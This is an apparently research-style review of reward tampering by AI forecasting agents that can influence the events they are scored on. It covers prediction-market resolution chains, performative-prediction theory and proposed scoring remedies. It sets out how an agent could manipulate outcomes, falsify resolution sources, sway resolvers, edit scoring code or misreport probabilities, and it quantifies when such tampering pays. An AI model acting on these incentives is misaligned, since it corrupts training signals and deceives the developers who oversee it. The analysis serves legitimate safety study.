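# Reward tampering by forecasting agents that can influence the events they are scored on

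## How forecasting agents are scored and where the score can be corrupted

A forecasting agent is an AI system that gathers information, states probabilities for future events and may take other actions through tools. Developers train these agents using a score for how closely their probabilities match what later happens. Reward tampering means raising that score by changing what goes into it instead of forecasting better, such as by causing the predicted event or falsifying the record of it. Other people, especially bettors, can do the same for their own reasons, and an agent trained on the results then learns from corrupted data.

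An agent's tools determine how much of this it could do itself. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems built on large language models, treats agency as a matter of degree. The systems range from models that read a question and output a probability to ones that search, call other programs, delegate work and choose each step based on the last. The survey lists the effect of deployed forecasts on the outcomes they predict among the field's open problems.

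### From the thermometer to the model

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. In April 2026 it ran questions like whether the weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport, outside Paris, would record a high of 22°C that day. The question for 18 April drew 762 traders and about $68,000 in volume, according to Struct, a site that mirrors Polymarket's listings. When a model trains on such a question, a chain connects the air temperature at the airport to the model's weights: the event, the resolution source, the rules, the resolver, the score and the model update.

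Outcome manipulation means acting on the event itself so that it turns out as predicted. When the event is the weather, such as a day's high at an airport, nobody can do much. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co. on Markets*, likewise notes that humans have very little control over the events behind the weather contracts on Kalshi, a US exchange. Other outcomes are much easier to manipulate. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, give as a sample test question which words Google will use on its next earnings call, with "Banana" among the options, and a single speaker on the call can settle that by saying the word.

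The ruling relies on a resolution source, which is a named record or measurement. For 18 April, Polymarket named the airport's history page on Weather Underground, a weather-data website. Source tampering means falsifying the sensor, map or report that people use to decide what happened, for example by holding a lighter under a thermometer. Michigan Public (2026) reported that in April 2026 French police were investigating possible tampering with the device at this airport. One station feeds several records, and someone who wanted to falsify a result would have to corrupt only the one named in the rules. Interactive Brokers warns customers that the US National Weather Service's running chart, its official daily report and the hourly readings on Weather Underground may disagree on a day's high. Kalshi settles daily temperature markets on the Weather Service's report and hourly ones on readings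 from The Weather Company.

The rules turn a record into a yes or a no. Kalshi's *NHIGH*, the terms of a contract on New York's daily high, bases the outcome on the maximum temperature in the Weather Service's report for Central Park. A contract on "greater than 56 degrees" does not pay at exactly 56, and Kalshi ignores any revision made after the contract expires. Polymarket's rules for a Paris question in June 2026, again as Struct copied them, set the precision at whole degrees and exclude revisions made after the first reading for the following day appears. These cut-offs let a market settle quickly, but a false reading still decides the outcome if meteorologists catch it after the cut-off.

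The resolver is the person or program that applies a question's rules to decide the outcome. On some markets the exchange does this; others use an optimistic oracle, which accepts a proposed outcome unless someone challenges it within a set time. Resolution manipulation means changing or misapplying the rules, or influencing the resolver. Kalshi's terms let the exchange review an outcome at its sole discretion, and name a new source after trading has begun if something damages the reliability of the old one. This discretion is a sensible defence against tampering with a source, such as warming a thermometer, but it also means that anyone who could sway the exchange's decision could change the result without touching the thermometer.

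The last two links are programs. One computes a score from the ruling and the stated probability, and the other uses that score to adjust the model's weights. Tampering here would mean editing the stored outcome, the recorded forecast or the scoring code, which requires access to the developer's computers but not to the outside world.

### The scores

The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of 22°C and y is the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the station records 22°C. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The same forecast scores ln 0.8, about −0.22, and values nearer zero are better.

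Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief, provided that the forecast does not affect the event. If an event has probability q, the expected Brier score of a forecast p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero when p equals q, so forecasting the true probability gives the lowest expected score. The second term is the event's uncertainty, which does not depend on p. A forecaster can reduce it on average by finding better evidence, which moves q towards 0 or 1. Heating the thermometer also moves q towards 1, and the formula does not distinguish this from finding better evidence.

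The rules penalize bad misses differently. A forecaster that gives probability zero to something that then happens loses 1 on the Brier score and an infinite amount on the logarithmic score, so developers who use the logarithmic score set a minimum probability. Many prefer the Brier score for training because it is bounded. Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable, because some researchers sum the squared errors over all possible outcomes. This doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, so the forecast above would score 0.08.

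### How outcomes train a forecaster

In reinforcement learning on outcomes, the developer has the model attempt the same question several times. Each attempt may include searches, page visits and reasoning, and ends in a probability. Once the outcome is known, a program scores every attempt. The common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's score with the group average, then adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

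Suppose the model makes four attempts at the 22°C question and gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the station does record 22°C. The rewards, as negative Brier scores, are −0.25, −0.16, −0.04 and −0.01, with a mean of −0.115. The last attempt scores 0.105 above the mean and the first scores 0.135 below it, so training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in the last attempt. The rewards would be the same if the station recorded 22°C because a bettor had warmed the sensor.

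In *ALPHABET* (October 2026), Ye, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model, GLM-4.5-Air, in this way. Their 3,965 training tasks came from 1,028 resolved Polymarket events, most of which the agent forecast at several dates before resolution. At each date, the agent could run Python code and search for and read archived news articles published by then. Training lowered the average Brier score, using the version that sums over options, from 0.731 to 0.626 on a benchmark of later events. To find the source of this improvement, the researchers saved the articles that the trained and untrained agents had retrieved and had various models forecast from each set. The trained agent's articles improved scores by 0.011 to 0.016, and its better use of the same articles improved them by about 0.06.

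Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 2,113 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket in *Do Your Own Research* (October 2026). The agent made eight attempts at each question, with up to ten turns and three web searches per attempt, and its reward was one minus the Brier score. In one run from an evaluation after training, it put the chance of a diplomatic meeting between Donald Trump and Iran by 30 June at 0.20. The question resolved "no", giving a Brier score of 0.04, which would have earned a reward of 0.96 in training. An attempt that submitted no probability earned 0.55, less than the 0.75 guaranteed by a forecast of 0.5, so the agent had no incentive to withhold a forecast. After training, the model's average error was within 0.002 of that of Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model, and it searched less than before.

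A proper score does not by itself guarantee honest probabilities. Standard GRPO also divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, and Ye and colleagues prove that this can shift the probability that training favours. In their runs, it made the model overconfident. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same effect, with 39.3% of one model's forecasts falling below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% when the division was removed. A model that gives near-certain forecasts may therefore have a flaw in its training and no intention of tampering with the outcome.

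### Resolved questions, open questions and live use

Both October papers train on questions that had already resolved. The high on 18 April has already been recorded when the agent forecasts it, so no tool call can change the weather, the reading or the ruling. The agent can attack only the developer's own software, namely the stored outcome and the scoring code, so it matters how well the developer isolates these from an agent that can run programs. However, any past tampering by people is already in the data. ALPHABET uses each event for nearly four tasks on average, and one bought ruling would supply the wrong answer to every task based on that event.

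FutureWorld trains on open questions. Each day the system collects about 2,000 candidate questions from 72 websites and keeps 500. One of its examples, whether the high in Dallas will be 84–85°F on 18 April, closely resembles the Paris question. The agent makes its forecasts at 20:00. At 20:30 the next day, programs written for each source fetch the outcomes, fill in the rewards (negative Brier scores again) and replay the stored attempts to update the model. For a full day, the event, the record and the ruling are all still to come, so in principle the agent could tamper with any of the three. In practice, Han and colleagues gave the agent only web search, which offers little means of heating a sensor. An agent trained in the same loop with a browser that can post, email and buy things would have more ways to tamper.

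In FutureWorld, the four attempts at a question share one real outcome. If the agent brought the event about in one attempt, the other three would benefit too, and training would favour that attempt only to the extent that its forecast was more confident than theirs. This weakens the incentive to influence events but doesn't remove it, since an agent that has fixed the result has good reason to forecast it confidently. FutureWorld also discards questions whose outcomes can't be retrieved at the scheduled time, an average of 35.65% of them. Anyone able to delay a publication past 20:30 could therefore remove a question from training without falsifying anything.

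In live use, the agent has tools, money or both, and can attempt any kind of tampering that these allow. Profit may replace the training reward. If the weights stay fixed, any tampering would come from habits and plans the model already has, although a developer who later trains on the trading record would reinforce whatever made money. Where the score depends on a later market price instead of an outcome, a trading agent can also move that price with its own orders. Research on training provides little evidence about tampering in live use. Turtel and colleagues, for instance, reported a profit of $52 on 1,265 questions, but the bets were hypothetical, one share each, and so could not affect the market.

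Another option is to leave outcomes out of training. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, had a second language model grade the agent's searches, evidence and reasoning without access to the outcomes. They did this because outcomes can take months to arrive and are a noisy signal. In 150 attempts at live questions, those with methodological errors were right about as often as those without. An agent trained this way gains nothing in training from influencing the event it forecasts, but it does gain from fooling the grader.

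### Who might tamper

| Who | What they can reach | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Whatever its tools can change: accounts, messages, web pages, files | Training reward or trading profit |
| Its operator | The same, plus stored outcomes and scoring code | Profit, or a flattering test result |
| Bettors | The event, the sensor, public pressure on the ruling | A payout |
| Question writers | Wording, thresholds, deadline, named source | A payout, if they or their friends also bet |
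| Resolvers | The ruling | A payout or a bribe |
| Data suppliers | The record before publication, and its timing | A payout through an accomplice, or a client's goodwill |

The model itself does the tampering only in the first row, and that is the only row where training can turn tampering into a habit. In the other rows, the agent may do nothing wrong and still end up worse, because somebody has corrupted the answers it learns from. Nearly all the recorded cases involve human bettors, so they are much better evidence of what is possible at each link than of what an AI system would choose to do.

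The Weather Company supplies data to verify some of Kalshi's weather markets and, under the same partnership, will show Kalshi's probabilities in its app and on its website, Gil reports. This gives the company more than one interest, which an auditor would note, though there is no sign of wrongdoing. Limits on stakes help a little. Kalshi's New York terms cap each member's position at $25,000, which also limits what one account could win through bribery.

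### What does not count as tampering

A forecaster can score well for bad reasons without changing the event or its measurement, most clearly by using inside information. An airport technician who reads the thermometer before the public does can bet on 22°C and win, and the reading is still true. The bet may be illegal and unfair to other traders, but the outcome is still a sound training label. Inside information and tampering can overlap, because someone who plans to warm the sensor also has inside information about tomorrow's high.

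Leaked answers also inflate scores. Xu and colleagues distinguish feature leakage, where the material given to the forecaster contains facts from after the forecast date, from parametric leakage, where the answer was in the model's original training data. Training on resolved questions risks both. Afifi and colleagues used only questions that resolved after the base model's release window. They also screened all retrieved text with a list of blocked sites, a date filter and a second model that checked each result for clues to the answer. A leak that gets past these checks makes the score overstate the forecaster's skill, but it doesn't change the event, the record or the ruling.

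Innocent influence is harder to distinguish from tampering because the forecast does change the event. A published warning of a flu outbreak may lead people to get vaccinated, which keeps the outbreak small and lowers the forecaster's score even though the warning was useful. If the warning had instead made the outbreak grow, the score would have improved, but this would not be tampering if the forecaster had simply reported what it believed. Influence becomes tampering when training rewards a system for effects that raise its score and the system learns to choose forecasts or actions in order to produce them. A single forecast is seldom enough to show which has happened.

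### Where the standard taxonomy fits and where it does not

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), the usual reference for the general problem, divides reward tampering into two kinds. Reward function tampering means improperly influencing the mechanism that turns information about the world into a reward, whether by rewriting its code or by corrupting the human feedback that shapes it. Input tampering means corrupting the information that reaches the mechanism. In the paper's running example, an agent in a grid should push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area. The agent tampers with the function if it flips the setting for the value of rocks, and with the input if it tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera lens.

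Some links in the forecasting chain are easy to classify. Rewriting the scoring code is function tampering, and warming the thermometer is input tampering. Bribing the resolver could be either, depending on what counts as the reward function. If the reward function is just the Brier formula, the resolver's ruling is one of its inputs, and a bribed resolver falsifies that input. If it is everything that turns a published reading into a score, the rules and the resolver are parts of it. Everitt and colleagues accept that their classification depends on which part of the environment one regards as the reward function. The broader definition suits forecasting better, since a resolver applies rules to evidence much as a program would, and under that definition resolution manipulation is function tampering.

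Outcome manipulation fits neither type. If somebody did heat the air over the runway, the thermometer and the resolver would both be right, and the program would compute the score correctly. This looks much more like what Everitt and colleagues call gaming, where an agent collects unintended reward from a function that works exactly as written, though they set such cases aside. The designers of the diamond grid want the agent to change the world by pushing diamonds, whereas a forecaster's job is to describe the world. The usual scores are the same whether or not the forecaster caused the outcome it predicted.

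One remedy that Everitt and colleagues analyse is to base the reward on the agent's own belief about the true state of things instead of on the sensor. An agent that held a lighter to the thermometer would then gain nothing, because it would still believe that the air was at 18°C, but an agent that heated the air to 22°C would still be rewarded because its belief would be correct. Even in the lighter case, the remedy works only if the question is reworded, because Polymarket and Kalshi both define the event as the recorded temperature, which would be 22°C.

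## Theory of forecasts that change their own outcomes

A forecaster that only states a probability may still influence the event, because people read the forecast and act on it. Researchers call a forecast performative if publishing it changes the probability of the event. For example, a prediction of high inflation can lead people to buy goods early, which pushes prices up. Proper scoring rules generally stop rewarding honesty in such cases, so a forecaster can improve its expected score by stating a probability it does not believe.

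### The bank run

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) describes this influence with a function f. If the forecaster reports p, the probability of the event becomes f(p). The forecaster knows f, but the people who score it do not. A report is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning that it is still accurate after it has influenced the event. Oesterheld and colleagues define honest reports as fixed points, because only a fixed point matches what the forecaster believes once the report is out. At least one fixed point exists if f is continuous, and exactly one exists if any change in the report changes the event's probability by a smaller amount.

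In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI forecasts a probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). The forecast matches the actual probability at the fixed points of f, which are 10%, 60% and 90%. A forecast of 10% leads few enough depositors to withdraw that the probability stays at 10%, while a forecast of 90% leads enough to withdraw that it stays at 90%. Both forecasts are accurate and have an expected Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better), so the AI has no scoring incentive to choose the one that makes a run unlikely.

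The AI's best option is instead to report a 100% chance of a run. Under the formula, the true probability is then 94.6% and the expected score is 0.054, the lowest of any report. The best reassuring forecast is about 3%, which leaves the probability of a run at 8.2% and gives an expected score of 0.078.

### A worked example

A simpler case shows where this incentive comes from. Suppose that lenders read a forecast p of whether a company will default, and that the probability of default is then f(p) = 0.21 + 0.3p. Raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the probability of default by three. The only fixed point is 0.30, because 0.21 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.30.

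Replacing the fixed true probability with f(p) gives an expected Brier score of (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)). The forecast now affects both the first term, which measures the forecast's inaccuracy, and the second, which measures the event's uncertainty. Substituting for f(p) gives 0.21 − 0.12p + 0.4p², which is lowest at p = 0.15, where the derivative −0.12 + 0.8p is zero.

| Report | True probability afterwards | Inaccuracy | Uncertainty | Expected score |
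|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.011 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| 0 | 0.210 | 0.044 | 0.166 | 0.210 |

The forecaster gets its best score by reporting half the honest probability of default. This forecast is wrong by more than ten percentage points, but it makes default less likely and therefore easier to predict. Even a forecast of zero scores as well as the honest forecast.

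Uncertainty is greatest at 50%, so the forecaster gains by pushing the event's probability away from 50%, towards whichever of 0% or 100% is nearer. If the fixed point were 0.70 and the influence equally strong, the best report would be 0.85. The report does not always move in the same direction as the event's probability. Suppose a higher forecast made lenders help the company, with f(p) = 0.39 − 0.3p. The fixed point would still be 0.30, but the best report would be about 0.34, because overstating the danger brings the true probability down to 0.29.

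The incentive depends heavily on how much the forecast influences the outcome. With a tenth of the original influence, f(p) = 0.291 + 0.03p, the best report is 0.294, and it improves the expected score by about 0.00004 over honest reporting. With twice the original influence, f(p) = 0.12 + 0.6p, the best report is zero, and the expected score falls from 0.21 to 0.12. Most questions put to a forecasting agent probably resemble the weak case, since few people change their plans because of one model's forecast. The strong case is more plausible when the forecaster is widely trusted, or when the question is about something that depends on confidence, such as a bank or a share price.

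### How wrong the best report can be

For the Brier score, the best report between 0 and 1 satisfies p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½), where f′(p) is the slope of f, or the strength of the influence. An accurate report makes the left side zero, so it can be the best report only if p is ½ or the influence at p is zero. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for smooth scoring rules that are strictly proper, meaning that the true belief is the only best report when forecasts have no influence. If f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fixed point.

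The same equation limits the error under the Brier score to half the maximum slope, since p is never more than ½ away from ½. In the default example, the limit is 0.15 and the actual error is 0.105. For other rules, the limit is the slope multiplied by how steeply the expected score of an accurate forecast changes with p, divided by how sharply the rule penalizes small misreports. The logarithmic score has a smaller limit, about 0.22 times the slope. Under it, the best report in the default example is about 0.205, which makes the true probability 0.27.

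Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using randomly generated linear functions for f. In the 948 runs that finished, the distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities had a mean of 0.10 and a median of 0.076. Because the functions were arbitrary, these figures show that such distances are possible, but they don't measure how often real forecasts have so much influence.

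### Changing the scoring rule

For yes-or-no questions, a developer who knows the maximum strength of the influence, measured as a slope, can choose a scoring rule that makes the error arbitrarily small. Under such a rule, the penalty for a small misreport grows with the reported probability p in proportion to e^(Kp), and the error is at most the maximum slope divided by K. With K = 30, the report with the best expected score in the default example is 0.314, and the true probability becomes 0.304.

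This guarantee makes accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. With K = 30, a small error near ⅔ lowers the expected score about 150 times as much as the same error near ½, so a model trained on this rule might forecast badly around ½. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The rule also still favours some fixed points over others, so whoever picks the rule also picks which outcome the forecaster will promote. The version above favours high probabilities and would push the newspaper's AI towards the 90% forecast, while its mirror image would favour 10%.

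This repair is impossible for questions with three or more outcomes, such as which of three candidates will win an election. Two-outcome forecasts lie on a line, so the penalties can rise steadily from one end to the other, but three-outcome forecasts fill a triangle. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any proper rule on three outcomes, some f makes the best report wrong by an amount at least proportional to the influence, when the influence is small.

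### Audits

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an auditor who fines the forecaster for misreporting. The forecast shifts the event's probability, and the expected fine grows with the gap between the forecast and the original probability. In the default example, the probability moves part of the way towards the forecast, which Chan calls drift.

Chan proves that under a strictly proper score, no penalty is large enough to make the honest report optimal, unless the original probability is 0, ½ or 1. The expected penalty for a small lie grows roughly with the square of the gap between the reported and honest probabilities, while the gain grows in proportion to the gap, so the gain exceeds the penalty when the lie is small enough. Larger penalties do shrink the lie. In the default example, an expected penalty of (p − 0.3)² raises the best report from 0.15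 to about 0.26, and a penalty five times as large raises it to 0.29.

Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount whatever it predicts and relying on the fine alone. This works only if the auditor can tell what the original probability was, and an auditor who knew that would have little need for a forecaster. Chan acknowledges this difficulty and adds that it is unclear how to impose the fine on an algorithm. A developer could subtract a penalty from the training reward, but would still need to know how large to make it.

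The original probability can also be the wrong target. In Chan's second model, a confident forecast makes the result closer, for example because supporters of a sure winner stay at home. If a candidate's original chance of winning is 0.9, reporting 0.9 lowers it to about 0.64. Chan's scheme rewards that report even though it is far too high by election day.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

Another approach is to score only forecasts that could not influence the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. On a small, random share of questions, the system hides the answer from everyone, and a program scores it after the outcome and rewards the oracle. People read the answers to all other questions, but the oracle gets no reward for them. Its best policy is therefore to report how likely the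 event would be if nobody read the report. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms with a causal diagram that this removes the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies, because the actual state of the world no longer affects the reward.

The drawback is that the answers people do read may be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a set amount if nobody saw the prediction, and 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit if people did. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. For a company that would earn 6 if the prediction were hidden, the network learns to predict 6, but the company earns 7.8 when that prediction is published. An accurate published forecast would have been 10.5.

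The design assumes that the oracle cannot corrupt the scoring program, and that nobody asks another oracle the same question after the first answer is hidden. Commenters in a forum thread, *problems with counterfactual oracles*, objected that the first assumption turns the whole problem into building a program that a very capable system cannot manipulate. They also pointed out that learning is slow when so few answers are scored, and that giving published answers zero reward could teach the oracle the wrong lesson. One suggested skipping the training update on published answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the world model that the system uses for planning.

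Hudson and Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, doubt that users would respect the second assumption. People want answers to important questions and would rephrase a question and ask again, so related forecasts could reveal information about a hidden one. Hiding forecasts can also fail when there is more than one oracle. If two companies each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices, each oracle assumes its forecast is hidden but expects people to read the other's. The only stable pair of forecasts is then a fixed point, which hiding the forecasts was meant to avoid.

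Training on live questions, as in FutureWorld, can unintentionally come close to this design. As long as nobody acts on the forecasts before the questions resolve, all of them are effectively hidden.

### Forecasts for each possible decision

When a forecast matters only because it informs a decision, the forecaster can give a separate probability of the outcome under each option. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with Covid-19. Suppose that policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases exceeds ½, and that there are many cases without distancing and few with it. Any single probability the forecaster gives will then be wrong. A pair of forecasts, many cases without distancing and few with it, is correct whatever the policymakers do.

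This requires that the forecast affect the outcome only through the decision, and that no hidden cause affect both. It suits a minister choosing a policy much better than it suits the bank run, where thousands of depositors make the relevant decisions. A forecast conditional on how many of them withdraw their money would leave little to predict.

Even when the condition holds, ordinary scores can reward a different lie, as Boeken and colleagues show with an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm. A manager wants a project to succeed and can choose plan A, which succeeds half the time, or plan B, which succeeds a quarter of the time. An honest forecaster leads the manager to choose plan A and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that plan A has a 20% chance, the manager chooses plan B, and the false claim is never tested. Plan B's result is easier to predict,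 so the forecaster's expected score improves to 0.19.

Boeken and colleagues offer two repairs. The first rewards the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turns out, and adds a bonus from a proper score that is too small to outweigh the difference between the best option and the next best. In the example, the plans' expected payoffs differ by 0.25, so success could earn 1 and the bonus could be at most 0.2. The manager must be able to value every outcome, know a minimum gap between the options, and always choose the option the forecasts favour. The scheme also gives the forecaster a direct stake in the event, which becomes a hazard if it can influence the event by means other than its forecasts.

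The second repair removes the reward for making events predictable. The scorer estimates the event's uncertainty from repeated outcomes and subtracts it from the penalty, which then measures only inaccuracy. In the default example, the honest forecast of 0.30 would have an expected penalty of zero, and the report of 0.15 would have one of 0.011. The three fixed points in the bank run would all have the same expected penalty. But the scorer needs at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast and decision to estimate the uncertainty. A hospital forecasting for many similar patients could supply these, but a single election or company default provides only one outcome.

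### Competing forecasters

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) has two or more forecasters advise the same decision-maker and rewards each with the difference between its own proper score and the average of the others'. These rewards always sum to zero. An event that is easier to predict improves everyone's proper score equally, so no forecaster gains by steering the decision towards it. The decision-maker also needs a rule for handling disagreement. In Hudson's main proof, it believes the more favourable forecast for each option, but the result also holds if it believes one forecaster chosen at random.

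In the project example, suppose one forecaster claims 20% for plan A while the other honestly says 50%. A manager who believes the more favourable figure chooses plan A. The liar's expected Brier score is 0.34 and its rival's is 0.25, so the liar loses 0.09 and the rival gains 0.09. If both claimed 20%, the manager would choose plan B, but either forecaster could gain by telling the truth. Hudson proves that the decision-maker picks the best option in every equilibrium, and that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules achieve this. Developers are therefore unlikely to get this incentive for honesty by accident.

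The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one forecaster had a larger information advantage on some options, it might gain by steering the decision towards them. The proof also requires that the forecasters do not collude and that the options are specific enough. In Hudson's example, a professor is choosing among restaurants, and a forecast could still nudge the professor towards a particular dish.

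Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on neural networks in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let training exploit each forecast's effect on the decision. With zero-sum scoring, the networks' accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. Without it, the networks became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose, but their accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Zero-sum scoring also removed manipulation that a network had already learned, and one version did so faster than training in which forecasts had no influence.

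### Training that takes outcomes as given

All of these remedies are for a forecaster that considers its report's effects when choosing what to report, but ordinary training does not necessarily produce such a forecaster. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider training that records an outcome and moves the forecast towards it, without accounting for the forecast's part in causing that outcome.

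In the default example, suppose a model starts with a forecast of 0.50. The true probability becomes 0.36, and retraining on the results moves the forecast to 0.36. The probability then becomes 0.318, and further retraining brings both to 0.30. Full retraining of this kind settles near a fixed point if the slope of f there is between −1 and 1, while small gradual updates need only a slope below 1. In the bank run, the slopes are 0.4 at the 10% forecast, about 1.2 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%. A model therefore ends at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above. Its forecasts become accurate in both cases, so the bank's actual risk also depends on where training began.

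Similarly, Oesterheld and colleagues show in a simple model that a prediction market's forecast is close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight, because a trader who can barely move the price does best by being accurate.

The protection depends on how the training method uses the score. Policy-gradient methods try different reports and reinforce those that score well. Treutlein and Hudson note that if each report affects the outcome it is scored on, these methods find the best-scoring report (0.15 in the default example) instead of the fixed point. A method that learns the average score of each possible report and picks the best does the same.

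GRPO is a policy-gradient method, but it compares attempts with one another. When those attempts share one outcome, as in FutureWorld, any effect of a published forecast on the event is common to all of them and should largely cancel out. The effects would not cancel in this way if a developer compared scores across separate questions, each with its own published forecast.

Selection can also restore the incentive. A developer who tries many training settings and keeps the model with the best live record will favour one that reports 0.15 over one that reports 0.30, even if both were trained with outcomes treated as fixed. In the default example, their Brier scores differ by 0.009, or by 0.018 if the score sums over both outcomes. That is slightly more than the ALPHABET agent gained from finding better articles, so a developer could easily mistake it for skill. Hudson adds that competition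 between companies could select for the same behaviour, and that a model that has learned to search among possible answers might choose the one with the best expected score.

Training a model only on resolved questions prevents its forecasts from influencing outcomes during training, but does not determine how it will forecast afterwards. Hudson and Treutlein point out that such a model has never been trained on a case in which its forecast could affect the outcome. It might have learned to predict what will happen once people read the forecast, to predict what would happen if nobody read it, or to give whichever forecast scores best, since all three policies earn the same score on resolved questions.

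## Theory of forecasters who can act on the event

An agent with tools can change an event even if nobody reads its forecasts. It could email the person who will decide the outcome, or place a large order. What it gains by doing this depends mainly on whether the developer scores its forecasts on their own or against other people's.

### What control is worth

Suppose an agent believes an event has a 30% chance of happening. An honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.21. If the agent can decide the outcome before it reports, it can pick either result, forecast it with certainty and score 0, an improvement of 0.21.

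If the agent has already reported 30%, forcing "no" fixes its score at 0.09, which is 0.12 better than the score it expects from leaving the event alone. Forcing "yes" fixes it at 0.49, which is 0.28 worse. For a forecast p below ½, forcing "no" improves the expected score by p(1 − 2p), which is at most 0.125. An agent that planned to act would have reported 0 or 1 from the start, so this case mostly concerns agents that notice the opportunity after reporting.

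The same logic applies when the agent has only partial control over the event. An agent that can lower the event's probability from 30% to 20% before reporting improves its expected score from 0.21 to 0.16. Raising the probability to 60% worsens the score to 0.24, and raising it helps only above 70%. Plain scores, which depend only on the agent's own forecast and the outcome, therefore reward the agent for making likely outcomes more certain.

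Scoring an agent relative to other forecasters gives it more reason to force an unlikely outcome than a likely one. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes how human forecasters on public platforms may compete on the difference between their Brier score, where lower is better, and their rivals'. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 1% chance and the agent agrees. If the agent forces "yes" and reports certainty, the crowd scores 0.98 and the agent scores 0, so the agent earns 0.98. Forcing "no" earns it 0.0001. Under the plain Brier score, forcing either outcome would improve the agent's expected score by 0.0099. The comparison therefore makes the unlikely outcome about 100 times more valuable to force and the likely one about 100 times less valuable.

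A bet works similarly. At one cent each, a dollar buys 100 contracts that each pay a dollar if the event happens. An agent that makes the event happen therefore gets back $100. A dollar bet on "no" at 99 cents returns about $1.01 if the event doesn't happen.

| Score | When the agent acts | Gain from forcing "yes" | Gain from forcing "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, belief 30% | Before reporting | 0.21 | 0.21 |
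| Brier, belief 30% | After reporting 30% | −0.28 | 0.12 |
| Logarithmic, belief 30% | Before reporting | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Logarithmic, belief 30% | After reporting 30% | −0.59 | 0.25 |
| Brier against a crowd at 1% | Before reporting | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| $1 bet, "yes" at one cent | Before betting | $99 | $0.01 |

Comparative scores also reward attempts to influence the event that may fail. Suppose the agent can raise the 1% chance only to 50%. Under the plain score, its expected loss would rise from about 0.01 to 0.25, so it does better to leave the event alone. When scored against the crowd, it can report 50% and expect to score 0.24. A dollar bet at one cent would also return $50 on average.

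If nobody can influence the event, subtracting the crowd's score does not change the best report. Once the agent can choose the outcome, it does best to choose the one on which the crowd's forecast scores worst. Hudson's zero-sum scoring, which stops forecasters from steering a decision-maker towards predictable options, has the same weakness. In *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a forum discussion of the idea, one commenter pointed out that a forecaster could bribe the expected winner of a presidential election to drop out and then bet on the rival. The reply was that a predictive model can, by default, only make predictions, but this is no safeguard when the model can also send messages and spend money.

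### Costs, penalties and other traders

Acting may take money, tool calls or time that the agent could have spent on research, and someone may catch it. An agent that maximizes its expected score tampers when the gain exceeds the score it loses by diverting those resources plus the expected penalty. Suppose acting takes no resources and the developer catches one attempt in ten. The penalty must exceed 2.1 to cancel the gain of 0.21 on the 30% event, and 9.8 to cancel the gain of 0.98 on the long shot. The worst possible Brier score is 1, so penalties of this size would dominate training, and a few false accusations could outweigh everything the agent had learned about forecasting.

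When forecasters bet money, the gain from forcing an event grows with the stake, but the cost usually does not. Suppose a bettor spends $1,000 on contracts at an average of five cents, and forcing the event costs another $5,000. The contracts pay $20,000. If the exchange catches the bettor one time in five and withholds the payout, the expected profit is still $10,000, and only a fine of more than $50,000 would make the scheme lose money on average. With a stake of $250, the scheme would lose money even without a fine, which is a good argument for limiting stakes.

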